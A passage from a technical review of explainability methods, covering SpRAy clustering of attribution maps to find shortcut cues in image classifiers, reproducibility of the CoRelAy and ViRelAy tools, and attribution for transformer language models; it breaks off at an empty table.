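vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over all linked pairs

An eigenvalue of zero therefore requires linked maps to have equal numbers. Giving every map the same number always meets this condition, so at least one eigenvalue is zero. If the graph has two unlinked parts, each part can have its own number, which adds a second zero eigenvalue. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate parts.

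### An example with six maps

Suppose a class has six photographs, and shrinking reduces each map to two numbers: the share of relevance on the horse and the share on the source tag.

| Map | Horse | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With ordinary (Euclidean) distance and k = 2, each map's nearest neighbours are the other two in its group (A, B, C or D, E, F), so the graph consists of two separate triangles. Each map has two links, so the block of L for A, B and C has the rows (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Multiplying this block by (1, 1, 1) gives zero, and multiplying it by (1, −1, 0) or (1, 1, −2) gives three times the same vector. The other triangle has an identical block, so the six eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The two zeros followed by a jump indicate two clusters.

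Real clusters are rarely so separate. Suppose the classifier uses both the horse and the tag in photograph D, so that D's map is (0.4, 0.5). D's two nearest neighbours are now C and E, but D is still one of F's two nearest neighbours. If the software links two maps whenever either is a near neighbour of the other, all the old links remain and one new link joins C to D. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The second is no longer zero, but the largest jump still comes after it.

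Its eigenvector is (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1). The entries are positive for A, B and C and negative for D, E and F, and those of the two linked maps, C and D, are closest to zero. K-means on these values recovers the two groups.

### How the settings change the clusters

Setting k, the number of neighbours, too high can hide the same two groups. If k = 3, every map in the original table has to link to a map in the other triangle, because its own triangle contains only two others. The eigenvalues become 0, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 6, and the jump after the second value is no larger than the jump after the first. With k = 5, every map links to every other, the eigenvalues are 0, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and the analysis finds a single cluster. This matters most for rare cues. If ten photographs in a class share a cue and k is 10 or more, each of the ten must link to at least one photograph without it.

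Weighted links reduce this problem but require another setting, σ. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe weighting each link between near neighbours by exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two maps. With σ = 0.2, the link between A and B has a weight of 0.88 and the link between C and D has a weight of 0.0005, so the extra links have little effect. With σ = 1, the weights are 0.995 and 0.74, and the groups again become hard to separate.

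Delzer and Bender also use a different Laplacian, which divides by the number or total weight of each map's links. For the two triangles joined by one link, where every link has weight 1, the second eigenvalue is then 0.20 instead of 0.44, so a published eigenvalue is hard to interpret without the formula used to compute it.

Normalisation matters because some libraries scale a map by the class score. If the software multiplies map B by 4 because the network was more confident, the result is (3.2, 0.4), which is more than twice as far from the original B as F is, even though the classifier relied on the same features. Clusters of unnormalised maps may therefore only separate confident predictions from less confident ones.

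Ordinary distance also compares maps pixel by pixel, so the position of a cue matters. A map of four pixels with all its relevance on the first, (1, 0, 0, 0), is as far from (0, 1, 0, 0) as from (0, 0, 0, 1). Adding up neighbouring pairs turns the first two maps into (1, 0) and the last into (0, 1), which is one reason to shrink maps before comparing them. Shrinking helps only with small shifts, so a watermark that appears in a random place on each photograph might still form no cluster. *Less is More* (2024) notes that clustering maps by visual similarity fails to group the same feature when its orientation differs, and proposes comparing images and maps together.

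### Horses, aeroplanes and ImageNet

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier, and to a deep network, both trained on PASCAL VOC. They identified four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier's maps for "horse":

- a horse and its rider
- a source tag on a portrait-format picture
- a source tag on a landscape-format picture
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

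The tag appears twice because its position differs between the two formats. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy produced this summary without human interaction, but the software returned only groups of maps. People had to recognise what the maps in each group had in common and decide whether it was a legitimate way to identify a horse. Hurdles are a borderline case because they are useful evidence in a photograph of a competition but misleading in one of an empty arena.

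The best evidence that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag comes from editing the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened its prediction but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The tag was already visible in individual heatmaps, so finding it again with SpRAy served mainly as a check. The deep network was a better test, because SpRAy found a pattern that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The network's maps for "aeroplane" had large eigengaps, and one group of maps focused on the borders of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the photographs at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly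 affected the network's output.

In 2026 Anders and colleagues repeated the horse analysis with their own software. The maps for "bird" formed one fairly even cloud, while those for "horse" had several small clusters to one side, each containing pictures with a slightly different copyright notice. They already knew what to look for, and they looked through several embeddings and studied the one they found most informative. The exercise shows that the software can reproduce the original finding, but not how often a newcomer would discover it.

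An even cloud of points doesn't guarantee that the model's strategy is sound, either. If every horse picture had carried the same tag in the same place, all the maps would have looked alike and no outlying cluster would have formed. SpRAy is suited to finding cues that some members of a class have and others lack.

ImageNet has far more classes than PASCAL VOC, and reading the eigenvalues for each class would take a long time. Anders, Weber and colleagues therefore extended SpRAy to rank the classes. A score called tau measures how well a linear boundary separates the clusters, and people begin with the classes that score highest. The researchers report finding biases and artefacts in ImageNet, the Adience face photographs and the ISIC 2019 skin lesion images. According to the 2026 article, the ImageNet analysis covered millions of images.

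A high tau score only means that the maps fall into distinct groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues show that a classifier may recognise one ship by its sails and another by its wheelhouse, and both are reasonable. Anders, Weber and colleagues accept that what counts as Clever Hans behaviour depends on what an expert expects of the model. Ranking classes by score shortens the list to inspect, but a class with a low score may still contain a spurious cue.

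### A planted mark in CIFAR-10

Anders and colleagues also tested their implementation with a cue they had planted. They paired each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with the one before it, which gave ten two-class tasks. For each task they trained a control network on the ordinary images and another on images where half of one class had a 2-by-2-pixel grey mark in the top left corner. They repeated this five times with different starting weights, for 100 networks in total.

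They then put the mark on every test image of the other class. Accuracy was consistently lower for the networks trained with the mark than for the controls, so those networks had learned to use it. If SpRAy could detect this, tau should have been higher for these networks. It was considerably higher in some of the ten tasks, but not consistently. Anders and colleagues had called tau a weak indicator beforehand and consider this result in line with their expectations.

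The experiment favoured SpRAy in several ways. The mark always had the same size and position, and it appeared on half of the class, so the two groups were equally large. Each network also had a clean control, which someone auditing a real classifier does not have. Without a control, the auditor needs a threshold for tau. Anders and colleagues don't propose one, so the experiment gives no detection rate.

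Tau may also be high for a clean network, because the clustering algorithm looks for groups that lie apart and tau then measures how far apart they lie. Even harmless variation can therefore produce a high tau. Anders and colleagues knew which images had the mark, so counting how many of those images ended up in the same cluster would have been a more direct test.

### How many images SpRAy labels correctly

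Delzer and Bender made such a count. They wanted to correct biased classifiers, and many correction methods require labels showing which training images contain the misleading cue. They therefore tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy and compared them with the true ones. Their test is not independent, because they belong to the same research group at the Technische Universität Berlin as two of the software article's authors, but its results are mostly unfavourable to SpRAy.

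They trained small image classifiers (ResNet-18) on five datasets, each with a known cue:

- Squares: the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling: the task is to recognise a smile, and the cue is how opaque a watermark is.
- CelebA Blond: the task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is the person's gender.
- Camelyon17: the task is to find cancer in tissue images, and the cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
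- Follicles: the task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the cue is their size.

Every dataset except Follicles had two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, 98 per cent of one class had the cue and 98 per cent of the other lacked it, leaving ten exceptions in each class of 500. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the cue, and the other class had ten exceptions. A classifier that relies on the cue gets these exceptions wrong, so they are the most important images for an analysis to find.

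Delzer and Bender obtained no usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions: both versions of CelebA Blond, one version of CelebA Smiling, and the symmetric version of Camelyon17, where they succeeded for only one class. They write that the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling failed, but two of their tables include results for that version and none for the asymmetric one, so the text is probably wrong.

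The table below shows how well they identified the rarer group in a class. The last column is calculated from the group sizes and accuracies they report.

| Dataset and class | Images in the rarer group | Images labelled as belonging to it | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark squares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright squares | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright squares | 10 | 9 | 9 |
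| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Follicles, early stage | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| Follicles, growing | 114 | 145 | 92 |

Overall accuracy would hide the errors. For the people who were not smiling, 472 of the 500 labels (94.4 per cent) were correct. Putting every picture in the larger group, without using SpRAy, would have been 98 per cent accurate.

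Delzer and Bender got these figures by trying many settings, looking at the resulting plots and keeping only the settings that separated the groups. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue in advance would have found the same clusters. They also trained only one network per dataset version, so the counts don't show whether retraining would produce the same clusters.

SpRAy may have failed on CelebA Blond partly because it groups images by what the network used, while the true labels record what the images contain. The networks relied on gender less than on most of the other cues, getting around 40 per cent of the worst group right, so even a perfect account of their strategies might not have separated men from women. This doesn't explain the failure on the asymmetric CelebA Smiling, where the network relied heavily on the watermark, getting only 1 per cent of the worst group right,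 and SpRAy still produced no usable labels.

The CelebA Smiling pictures may have been harder to cluster than the horse pictures, because every one had a watermark and its opacity varied continuously from invisible to solid. There may have been no natural gap between the groups for any clustering method to find.

### Finding clusters by hand

Delzer and Bender drew most of their clusters by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots. The four clustering algorithms they tried (k-means, agglomerative clustering, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN) almost never gave usable labels, and only DBSCAN occasionally came close. They suspect this was because the groups differed so much in size.

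K-means illustrates the problem because it minimises the sum of squared distances between points and the centre of their cluster. Suppose 490 points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ten others lie at 1.5. Separating the two groups gives a sum of about 41. Cutting the large group in half and adding the ten points to the nearer half gives about 16, which makes it the better k-means solution even though it splits the majority and hides the exceptions. The CIFAR-10 experiment used HDBSCAN for clustering, and the groups were equally large.

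The setting with the largest effect was the network layer at which Delzer and Bender computed the attributions. SpRAy can compare relevance scores from inside the network as well as pixel maps. For background brightness in Squares, an intermediate layer separated the groups better than the second-to-last one. For the other datasets, layers near the output usually worked best. Delzer and Bender found the right layer by trial and error, which requires being able to recognise a good result.

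The plots also depend on the settings of t-SNE and UMAP. Delzer and Bender got their best results with a t-SNE perplexity (roughly, the number of neighbours considered for each point) between 10 and 70, and with 5 to 60 neighbours in UMAP. The UMAP plots had sharper boundaries but tended to split the majority into several pieces, which could look like extra strategies to someone who doesn't know how many to expect. The t-SNE plots more often showed a smooth transition from one group to the other. Delzer and Bender recommend looking at several plots together.

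On the CelebA datasets, heatmaps that people could easily interpret often failed to separate the groups, while poor-looking heatmaps produced good clusters on Squares. SpRAy depends on maps within a group resembling each other and differing from those outside it. A composite that scores well on faithfulness may therefore be no better for clustering.

Errors in the labels can affect attempts to repair the network. The correction method RR-ClArC estimates the direction inside the network that corresponds to the cue and retrains the network to be less sensitive to it. On Follicles, it raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 72.5 to 79.8 per cent with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8 per cent with the SpRAy labels. On the symmetric Squares, accuracy was higher with the SpRAy labels than with the true ones (86.8 against 79.6 per cent), although a few of the SpRAy labels were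 wrong. Delzer and Bender used as few as two validation images per rare group to choose among settings, so chance probably explains part of these differences.

### Whether a cluster reflects the model or the images

Some clusters that Delzer and Bender found were unrelated to the planned cue. In Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital had a black bar across them and formed their own cluster. In CelebA Blond, images often clustered by background colour. Both could be newly discovered cues, since the bar appeared in only one class and the background may have been correlated with hair colour in the sample. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these cues and did not pursue them.

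The maps may also differ because the images differ. In Clark and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs, a watermark received attribution whether or not it had been a useful cue in training. Watermarked photographs could therefore form a cluster even if the network's answers hardly depend on the watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues ruled this out for the horses by removing and inserting the tag. A cluster is a reason to run such a test, but it does not by itself show that the network relies on the feature.

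Clustering the images as well as the heatmaps offers a partial control. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) used SpRAy on classifiers of brain scans, and clustered both the scans and their heatmaps after reducing them to a resolution of 2 millimetres. If the same groups appear in both, they may come from the scanner or the preprocessing, though the network might still be using the difference between them. Groups that appear only in the heatmaps are better evidence of something the classifier does.

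### Later methods

Several newer methods compare concepts instead of pixels. In the deeper layers of an image classifier, individual channels often respond to recognisable things such as a mouth or a watermark. Concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP, passes relevance only through chosen channels to measure how much each one contributed. If a watermark moves from the left corner to the right, its relevance falls on different pixels, but the total relevance of a "watermark" channel may stay about the same.

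Prototypical concept-based explanations, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, build on this idea by grouping the predictions for a class by the relevance of such concepts and describing each group with a typical example. Anders and colleagues mention the method alongside SpRAy as a way to automate the search for strategies. Delzer and Bender used concept relevance propagation on internal layers and still failed on four of the nine dataset versions, which suggests that concepts alone do not solve the problem.

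Counterfactual knowledge distillation tests the effect of a cue directly, without clustering. A generative model changes each image just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and an expert judges whether the true class has changed too. If the classifier switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the watermark became darker, the expert rejects the new label, and the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, it gave the best average accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions.

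However, Bender helped develop that method, and a network trained on balanced data replaced the expert. A person would have had to judge 4,000 pictures, four altered versions of each of 1,000 images. Drawing a line around a cluster, if there is one, takes far less work.

Foundation models, which learn general representations for use in many tasks, raise a different difficulty. SpRAy normally explains the score of a class, but a model trained without class labels has no such score. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) instead explains why such a model treats two images as similar. The model turns an image x into a list of numbers Φ(x), and the similarity of two images is the dot product

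k(x, x′) = Φ(x)ᵀΦ(x′)

Suppose the list has one number for written marks on an X-ray and one for the state of the lungs. If two X-rays have the lists (3, 1) and (3, −1), their similarity is 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8. They count as similar because of the writing, although their lungs differ. In a real model the numbers have no labels, so the study used BiLRP, a form of LRP that finds which pairs of features in the two images produce the similarity.

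For PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, the feature pairs behind the similarity scores were mostly annotations on the X-rays, not signs of disease. Clusters in a t-SNE plot of the model's representation also predicted the source of an X-ray better than whether the patient had COVID-19. The plot alone shows only that the representation contains information about the source, but the BiLRP maps show that the similarity scores depend on that information. Any classifier built on this representation could have the same problem.

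Extending this analysis to a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, because 1,000 images form 499,500 pairs. Researchers who can't explain every pair must choose which to examine, and a few striking pairs, like a few striking heatmaps, are weak evidence for a general claim.

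## Software for running and sharing dataset-wide analyses

Repeating a dataset-wide analysis requires the same data and processing steps, as well as the trained network and the attribution method. Suppose a paper reports that 40 of 500 horse photographs form a cluster because of a source tag. To check this, another team has to compute attribution maps for the same 500 photographs, shrink and normalise the maps in the same way, link each map to the same number of neighbours and draw the same boundary around the cluster. Any of these steps can differ without causing an error message.

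Anders and colleagues wrote two programs for dataset-wide analysis, for use with their attribution library Zennit. CoRelAy is a Python library that runs the analysis, and ViRelAy is a web application for exploring the results. The table lists what another team needs to reproduce an analysis and where to find it in the two programs.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it | Where it is kept |
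|---|---|---|
| Which images belong to each class, and in what order | Cluster labels end up on the wrong photographs | ViRelAy analysis file |
| Which class the maps explain | One team explains the true class and the other the predicted class | ViRelAy project file |
| The attribution scores as numbers | Recomputing them on other hardware gives different maps | ViRelAy attribution file |
| The steps and their settings | A different number of neighbours merges two clusters | CoRelAy script |
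| The embeddings and clusters | t-SNE produces a different plot | ViRelAy analysis file |
| The points a person selected | Nobody knows which images a hand-drawn cluster contained | Selection exported from ViRelAy |
| Trained weights, software versions and seeds | The same script gives different results | The researcher has to add these |

### How CoRelAy divides up an analysis

In CoRelAy, a processor is one operation on the data, such as k-means clustering. Each of its parameters has a name, a permitted type and usually a default. A pipeline is a series of tasks, each of which holds one processor that the user can replace.

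An example pipeline in CoRelAy's *Basic Usage* has one task that measures the distances between samples and another that turns these distances into link weights. The second task's default processor uses σ = 1, and a user who wants σ = 0.1 can replace it without changing the rest of the pipeline. Tasks can also restrict the type of processor they accept. With such a restriction, the program stops with an error if someone uses a clustering algorithm in place of a distance measure, instead of drawing a meaningless plot.

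No such check can tell whether σ = 1 suits the data, and for the six maps in the earlier example it did not.

A processor called Parallel passes the same data to several other processors, so one pipeline can run k-means with many numbers of clusters. Researchers can then easily report how the result depends on that number, although they are not required to.

### What the software recomputes after a change

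CoRelAy can save a processor's output to disk and reuse it. It identifies the output by a hash, a short code computed from the processor's input and some information about the processor. If the hash matches a saved one, CoRelAy loads the saved output instead of computing it again.

Ecosyste.ms' *corelay* reproduces an example script that analyses 64 arrays of random numbers in the shape of small colour images. It adds up the colour channels, normalises and flattens the arrays, computes a spectral embedding with eight eigenvalues, and then runs t-SNE and 18 versions of k-means, with 2 to 19 clusters. If a user has already run the script and now adds a version with 20 clusters, the following happens:

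1. The three preprocessing steps run again, because the script gives them no storage.
2. The steps that compare the samples and build the neighbour graph also run again, for the same reason.
3. The embedding step receives the same input as before, so CoRelAy loads the saved embedding.
4. The 18 earlier clusterings and the t-SNE plot load from disk too.
5. K-means with 20 clusters runs for the first time.

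The second step, computing pairwise distances, can take a long time with real data, because 64 images form 2,016 pairs but 10,000 form about 50 million. Storing the distances separately avoids repeating this work.

Other changes affect more of the pipeline. Using 16 eigenvalues instead of eight changes the embedding, so t-SNE and every version of k-means have to run again. Adding one photograph changes the input to every step, so nothing can be reused.

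A researcher who recomputes the maps but forgets to rerun the clustering may plot the new maps with the old cluster labels. CoRelAy's caching also prevents this common mistake when the whole pipeline runs, because the new maps have a different hash.

### When a cache returns the wrong result

Anders and colleagues describe the hash as covering the input data and the parameters. According to an older CoRelAy reference page, however, a processor's identifiers include only its class name and the parameters that the programmer has marked as identifiers. In the current CoRelAy reference, parameters are unmarked by default. If the cache relies on these identifiers, as seems likely, changing an unmarked parameter does not change the hash, so CoRelAy returns the old result.

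*Basic Usage* contains a processor that multiplies its result by a parameter that is 2 by default and isn't marked as an identifier. If caching is on and a user changes the parameter to 3, the processor might still return the output for 2. Developers can test their processors for this problem by changing each parameter in turn and checking that the output changes.

Fixing a bug in a processor, or updating the scikit-learn library that does the clustering, may not change the hash either, because the class name and parameters stay the same. The cache could then keep returning results from the old code.

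Random seeds are a subtler problem. The example script sets NumPy's seed outside the pipeline. Suppose a researcher loads real attribution maps from a file and reruns the clustering with five seeds to see whether the clusters are stable. If the seed isn't part of the hash, the cache returns the first run's clusters all five times, and they look perfectly stable even though the clustering ran only once.

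The cache can also change the random numbers that a new step receives. In a fresh run, the 18 earlier versions of k-means draw random numbers before the version with 20 clusters starts. If the script loads their results from disk instead, it skips those draws, so the 20-cluster version starts from different numbers. The same script with the same seed can produce different clusters depending on what was already in the cache. Researchers can avoid all these problems by using a separate cache for each seed and running the final analysis once from an empty cache.

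The hash is also unsuitable for proving that a file is unaltered. The CoRelAy reference describes it as non-cryptographic, which is fine for finding saved results but offers little protection against deliberate changes. A team that archives its data should also publish a cryptographic checksum such as SHA-256.

The example stores its cache in HDF5, a file format for large numerical arrays. Joblib, a general caching tool for Python, uses pickle files, which can run hidden code when opened, and its documentation includes a security warning about them. HDF5 is therefore a better choice for files that strangers will download. CoRelAy also has a pickle option, which its storage reference labels experimental.

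### Sharing results with ViRelAy

ViRelAy keeps images, attributions and analyses in separate files, so a team can redo the clustering without changing the attributions. The images can be in an ordinary folder or an HDF5 file. The attribution file also contains each image's true label and the model's output scores, so readers can see which images the model got wrong. The analysis file lists the images in each class and stores their embeddings and clusters. It can also record that a t-SNE plot was based on the spectral embedding rather than directly on the attributions.

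A short text file, the project file, links all of these. Each project has one dataset and one attribution method but can have any number of analyses. To compare LRP with Integrated Gradients, a user opens two projects and switches between their tabs.

The sample in ViRelAy's *Project File Format* gives the model as VGG16, the dataset as CIFAR-10 and the attribution method as "LRP Epsilon Gamma Box". It also specifies that the attribution maps explain the true label, which matters when the model is wrong. If the model classifies a horse as a dog, the map for "horse" may look quite different from the map for "dog". The file locations are relative to the project file, so the whole folder still works after someone moves it to another computer.

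The sample has no entry for the trained weights, the version of Zennit, the values of ε and γ, or the seed. Readers of a project like this can examine the published clusters in detail, but they need the scripts, the weights and a list of software versions to recompute them.

Users can export their current view as a small file that records the chosen analysis, class, clustering, embedding, colours, display mode and selected points. This would be useful for studies like Delzer and Bender's, where people drew most of the clusters by hand, because other researchers could see exactly which images each cluster contained.

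ViRelAy can also put the selection into a web address. But by default it runs on the user's own computer, and the address begins with "localhost", which refers to whichever computer opens the link. The link therefore works for a colleague only if they are running the same project or the team has put ViRelAy on a shared server.

According to the README in Ecosyste.ms' *virelay*, ViRelAy accepted only images in 2025 and required each attribution map to have the same shape as its image. Researchers would need to enlarge a coarse Grad-CAM heatmap first, and would need different software for text or tables. CoRelAy is not limited to images, so they can still use it to cluster explanations of other kinds of data.

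### Building the same analysis with other tools

Anders and colleagues compare CoRelAy with three general tools for running a series of computations, based on how much extra work each would take.

| Tool | Designed for | Extra work for SpRAy |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn pipelines | Machine learning on one computer | Writing the missing SpRAy steps and the export to ViRelAy |
| Luigi | Long batch jobs, often thousands of tasks, with a central scheduler | The same, plus running a scheduler that SpRAy rarely needs |
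| Apache Airflow | Scheduling and monitoring jobs across many machines | The same, plus more complicated code |

Scikit-learn is the closest alternative to CoRelAy. It can also cache intermediate results, and CoRelAy uses it for k-means and t-SNE. Anders and colleagues argue that one computer is usually enough even for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which removes the main reason to use Luigi.

This argument is reasonable, but they don't support it with figures for working hours or lines of code. Part of CoRelAy's advantage is that it writes files for ViRelAy, which doesn't help someone who only wants cluster labels and a scatter plot. A laboratory that already runs Airflow every day may also find adding a job easier than learning a new library.

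### Keeping the software working

An analysis may become impossible to repeat because its software no longer runs. The LRP Toolbox, an early collection of LRP implementations, included one for the deep-learning framework Caffe. Caffe reached end of life in 2018, and nobody actively maintains the toolbox now. Anders and colleagues list TorchRay as unmaintained since October 2019 and DeepExplain since August 2020. Repeating a study that used either one may require a preserved copy of its whole software environment.

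Updates can break old scripts too. CoRelAy 1.0.0 introduced a new way to declare parameters and came with a migration guide. A script that defines its own processors should therefore name the version it was written for.

Anders and colleagues use automated tests to catch such problems in their own code. They aim for tests that run every line and branch, and a server runs them on several versions of Python whenever the main code changes. Other tools check the code for style and common mistakes.

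As they acknowledge, tests can run every line of code without covering every case. For example, a test with only positive activations could run every line of the Captum rule that may mishandle negative ones and still pass. Tests also tend to miss errors in documentation, such as Zennit's incorrect description of α and β.

CoRelAy and ViRelAy seem to depend on very few people for maintenance. In the latest year covered by Ecosyste.ms, one person opened all 17 of CoRelAy's new issues (bug reports and requests) and one person submitted all 16 proposed code changes. For ViRelAy, one person opened all 45 new issues and one person submitted all 30 proposed code changes. Anders and colleagues describe "an expanding community of contributors" around their three packages, but that community may have grown mainly around Zennit.

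The number of reported bugs is hard to interpret for the same reason. ViRelAy's tracker had 12 issues labelled as bugs, while none of the common labels on CoRelAy's 18 issues was for bugs. CoRelAy may have fewer faults or too few users to find them. In a month, CoRelAy had 379 downloads from Python's main package index and ViRelAy had 44.

### What users ask for help with

Questions on public forums give some idea of where users of explanation software get stuck. Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the black box*, collected 999 questions from three Stack Exchange sites, including Stack Overflow. They used an algorithm to sort the questions into ten topics, then read a sample of 276 to divide these topics further.

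Troubleshooting made up 38 per cent of the questions, more than any other category. In the sample, errors while running a tool and the appearance of plots each accounted for 8.7 per cent of questions. Another 6.2 per cent concerned incompatible libraries or versions. This share rises to 8.7 per cent with the version problems that Sayyadnejad and colleagues filed under SHAP and plotting.

They report that 94 per cent of the questions about incompatible libraries had no accepted answer, the highest share of any subtopic, but there were only 17 such questions, 16 of them without an accepted answer. An answer counts as accepted only if the person who asked marks it, so some of these problems may have been solved.

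The study provides little evidence about LRP software. Only five questions in the sample were about LRP or gradient-based methods, while SHAP accounted for about two-thirds of the questions about specific explanation tools. The tags used to find questions did not include Zennit or Captum.

Forum questions also cover only the problems that users notice. Users ask for help when an installation fails with an error message. A script that silently applies the wrong LRP rule to 999 of 1,000 photographs is worse for reproducibility, but nobody asks about it because the heatmaps look plausible.

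### For and against shared code

The strongest argument for standard software is that it removes accidental differences in implementation. Two teams that use the same version of CoRelAy with the same settings won't get different clusters because one divided the Laplacian by the number of links and the other didn't. Any remaining differences in their results are more likely to come from the models or the data, which the teams meant to study.

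But both teams will also agree if they use the same faulty code. Suppose each implementation has a 10 per cent chance, independently of the others, of containing a mistake that changes the conclusion. For the last row of the table, suppose also that more testing has cut a shared library's chance of such a mistake to 2 per cent.

| Software used by two teams | Both right | Both wrong | One right, one wrong |
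|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate implementations | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| One shared library | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| One shared library, better tested | 98% | 2% | 0% |

When two separate implementations agree, the conclusion is at least 98.8 per cent likely to be free of such mistakes (81 out of 82). The figure stays at 90 per cent if both teams used the same library, because the second result provides no new information about the code. The better-tested library is about as reliable as two separate implementations that agree, and the teams don't have to investigate the 18 per cent of cases where separate implementations would have disagreed. So the case for sharing code depends largely on how well the code has been tested.

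Separate implementations aren't always independent. Two programmers who work from the same article may miss the same detail, such as the rescaling step for infidelity, and then take their matching scores as confirmation that their code is correct.

People can at least trace a mistake in shared code. Once someone finds it, a single correction fixes the library for everybody, and readers can check papers that report their software version. If 50 laboratories each write their own script, a mistake in one of them may never be found.

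Default settings carry a similar risk even when the code is correct. If 50 papers use the same default number of neighbours and none finds a small cluster, the number may be too high to reveal one. The 50 papers would still look like strong evidence that no such cluster exists. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by varying the shared library's main settings. Testing the library on a small example with a known answer, such as the six maps, helps catch errors in the code.

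An experiment is needed to test whether adopting a common tool makes explanation research more reproducible. Anders and colleagues present this as an aim of their software, but neither of their demonstrations tests it. They ran the horse and CIFAR-10 analyses themselves and didn't compare them with analyses by people who used other software. Gundersen and colleagues found that papers with shared code and data were easier to reproduce, but those papers didn't have to use the same library, so the finding doesn't show whether a common tool helps.

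In a direct test, organisers could give 40 teams the same attribution maps and written description of an analysis. Half the teams, chosen at random, would use CoRelAy, and the other half would write their own code. The organisers would measure how closely each team's clusters matched the original ones. They would also need to know the correct clusters in advance, for instance by planting a cue in the images, because otherwise a mistake in CoRelAy that every team using it reproduced would count as a success.

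## Attribution and interpretability libraries for transformer language models

A language model such as GPT-2 or Llama reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Attribution libraries for these models have the same problems as those for image classifiers, including unreported defaults, disputed baselines and code that fails without an error message. Text and the transformer architecture add new choices. Many researchers now study the model's internal components as well as its input, and the results of this work depend on still more settings.

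### Choosing the output and the unit of text

A language model makes a prediction for every token it writes, unlike an image classifier, which makes one per photograph. An answer of 30 tokens has 30 explanations, each with scores for the prompt and for the part of the answer already written. In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) present a library that lets the user select one output token at a time. They recommend generating the answer before passing it to the library. This also prevents random sampling from changing the text between runs.

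A researcher explaining a single token must still choose between explaining its raw score and explaining the difference between its score and another token's. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The word "The" adds 3 to the raw scores of both "are" and "is", while "keys" adds 2 to "are" and nothing to "is". "The" ranks first if the researcher explains the score of "are". If the researcher explains the difference, "keys" gets 2 and "The" gets 0, so the difference is the better choice for finding out why the model chose the plural.

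A token enters the network as a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small. Libraries have to combine the attributions for these entries into one score per token. If the gradient is (2, −2) and the embedding is (1, 1), summing the absolute gradients gives 4, but summing gradient × input gives 0. Interpreto's gradient-based methods multiply gradients by the input by default, so its "Saliency" with default settings is closer to gradient × input than to the original saliency map.

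Scores for word pieces also need to be combined into a score for the whole word. If a tokeniser splits "unhelpful" into three pieces with scores of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.2, the word scores 0.3 using the sum, 0.1 using the average and 0.6 using the largest score. A neighbouring word with a score of 0.25 would rank below "unhelpful" using the sum but above it using the average. Of these methods, only the sum preserves completeness. Interpreto reports scores for whole words by default, and users can switch to tokens or sentences.

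Like pixel flipping, methods that remove tokens need a replacement for what they remove. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning and moves "good" one position earlier. A mask token keeps the positions, but GPT-2, unlike BERT, did not see mask tokens in training. An embedding of zeros does not correspond to any word. Interpreto's perturbation methods work on tokens and its gradient methods on embeddings, so two methods from the same library may measure importance against different references.

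### How relevance passes through attention

An attention head gives each earlier token a score xᵢ, turns the scores into weights sᵢ with a softmax and uses them to average the tokens' values vᵢ:

output = Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ

The usual rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do not cover the product of attention weights and values, because both depend on the input. In 2022, Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights as constants, so all relevance goes to the values. The explanation then shows what information an attention head moved, but not why it attended to the tokens it did.

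Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, introduced a variant that also explains the weights. According to Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, it divides the relevance R of a product a · b equally:

Rₐ = R_b = ½R

It then applies gradient × input to the softmax. If weight i has received relevance Rᵢ, this gives its score

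Rᵢ(score) = xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Suppose an attention head has weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 2 and −2. Its output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and it receives relevance 1. Scores of 1.10 and 0 produce these weights, but so do scores of 2.10 and 1, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

| Rule | Value 1 | Value 2 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
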